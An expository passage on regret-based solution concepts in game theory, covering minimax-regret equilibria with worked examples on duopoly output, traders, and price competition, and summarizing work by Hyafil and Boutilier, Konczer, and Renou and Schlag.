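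In the duopoly with unknown costs, minimizing regret removes the caution. A firm's regret is the square of the distance between its output and the best output for its true cost. To minimize its largest regret, it chooses the midpoint between the best outputs for costs of 0 and 36, which is the best output for a cost of 18. Both firms therefore make 34 units, as in the nominal game. A firm that knew its cost was between 35 and 36 would plan for 35.5, so the lower edge of the set now matters as well as the upper one, though the values between them still don't.

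Equilibria exist by the same fixed-point proof as before. For a fixed utility function and fixed rival strategies, the best achievable payoff is a constant, so regret is linear in the player's own mixed strategy. The largest regret is therefore convex, just as the worst-case payoff is concave.

*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2004) applies this argument to players who know their own types but not their rivals'. In a minimax-regret equilibrium, every type of every player minimizes its largest regret over the rivals' possible types, given the rivals' plans. Hyafil and Boutilier prove that such an equilibrium exists in mixed strategies if there are finitely many players, actions and types. An ex post equilibrium is the special case in which nobody can have any regret.

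For the two traders who compete with the same goods, each brings ice cream with probability 0.63 in the minimax-regret equilibrium and 0.27 in the robust equilibrium. In the minimax-regret equilibrium, each trader's expected payoff is 1.72 in the sun and 0.61 in the rain, compared with 0.93 in either weather in the robust equilibrium.

Konczer proves that a player who minimizes regret never acts as if certain of one state, unless one action is best in every state. A worst-case player can act that way, as when a firm plans for a cost of 36. Konczer also distinguishes two ways of measuring regret in a game. Suppose Bob tosses a coin to choose a concert, and Alice wants only to meet him. If she compares her choice with the best response to a coin toss, she has no regret, because both concerts give her the same chance of meeting him. If she compares it with the choice she would have made after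 seeing the coin land, her average regret is 1/2. Hyafil and Boutilier use the first comparison, and so does Konczer, who argues that the second leads to inconsistencies when one decision is part of another.

Regret also has a drawback, because an option nobody uses can change what a player does. Suppose the single trader could also bring rubber boots, which lose 9 in the sun and earn 5 in the rain. The trader still never brings boots, but bringing ice cream on a rainy day now causes a regret of 5 instead of 2. The probability of bringing ice cream falls from 2/3 to 1/6, whereas for a worst-case trader it stays at 1/3.

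Renou and Schlag accept that a player who minimises regret may choose differently depending on which other options are present, because experiments show that people behave this way. This evidence supports regret as a description of behaviour, but it does not show that a player ought to choose this way.

### Regret about what rivals will do

Renou and Schlag's "minimax regret equilibrium" addresses a different problem, in which players know all the payoffs but doubt that their rivals are rational or will play as expected. In the main version, each player believes that the rivals will follow their equilibrium strategies with probability 1 − ε and might do anything otherwise. Each then minimizes the largest expected regret. Players in strategically robust games have similar doubts but maximize worst-case payoffs.

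Renou and Schlag apply the idea to firms that compete on price. Suppose two firms have no costs, a single customer will pay up to 1, and the firm with the lower price makes the sale. If a firm's rival might charge any price, including 0, the firm's worst-case profit is 0 whatever it charges, so worst-case reasoning can't help it choose a price.

Regret does give guidance, because the firm can err either by charging much less than its rival and missing out on a higher price, or by charging more and losing the sale. When ε = 1, the firm balances these two mistakes by drawing its price at random between 0.37 and 1, with lower prices more likely. Its expected regret is then at most 1/e (about 0.37), whatever its rival charges. If both firms do this, each earns 0.26 on average, whereas in the ordinary Nash equilibrium both charge 0 and earn nothing.

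Renou and Schlag find that prices also stay above cost for smaller positive values of ε, and approach cost as the number of firms grows. They argue that the resulting spread of prices matches what researchers have observed in experiments and real markets.
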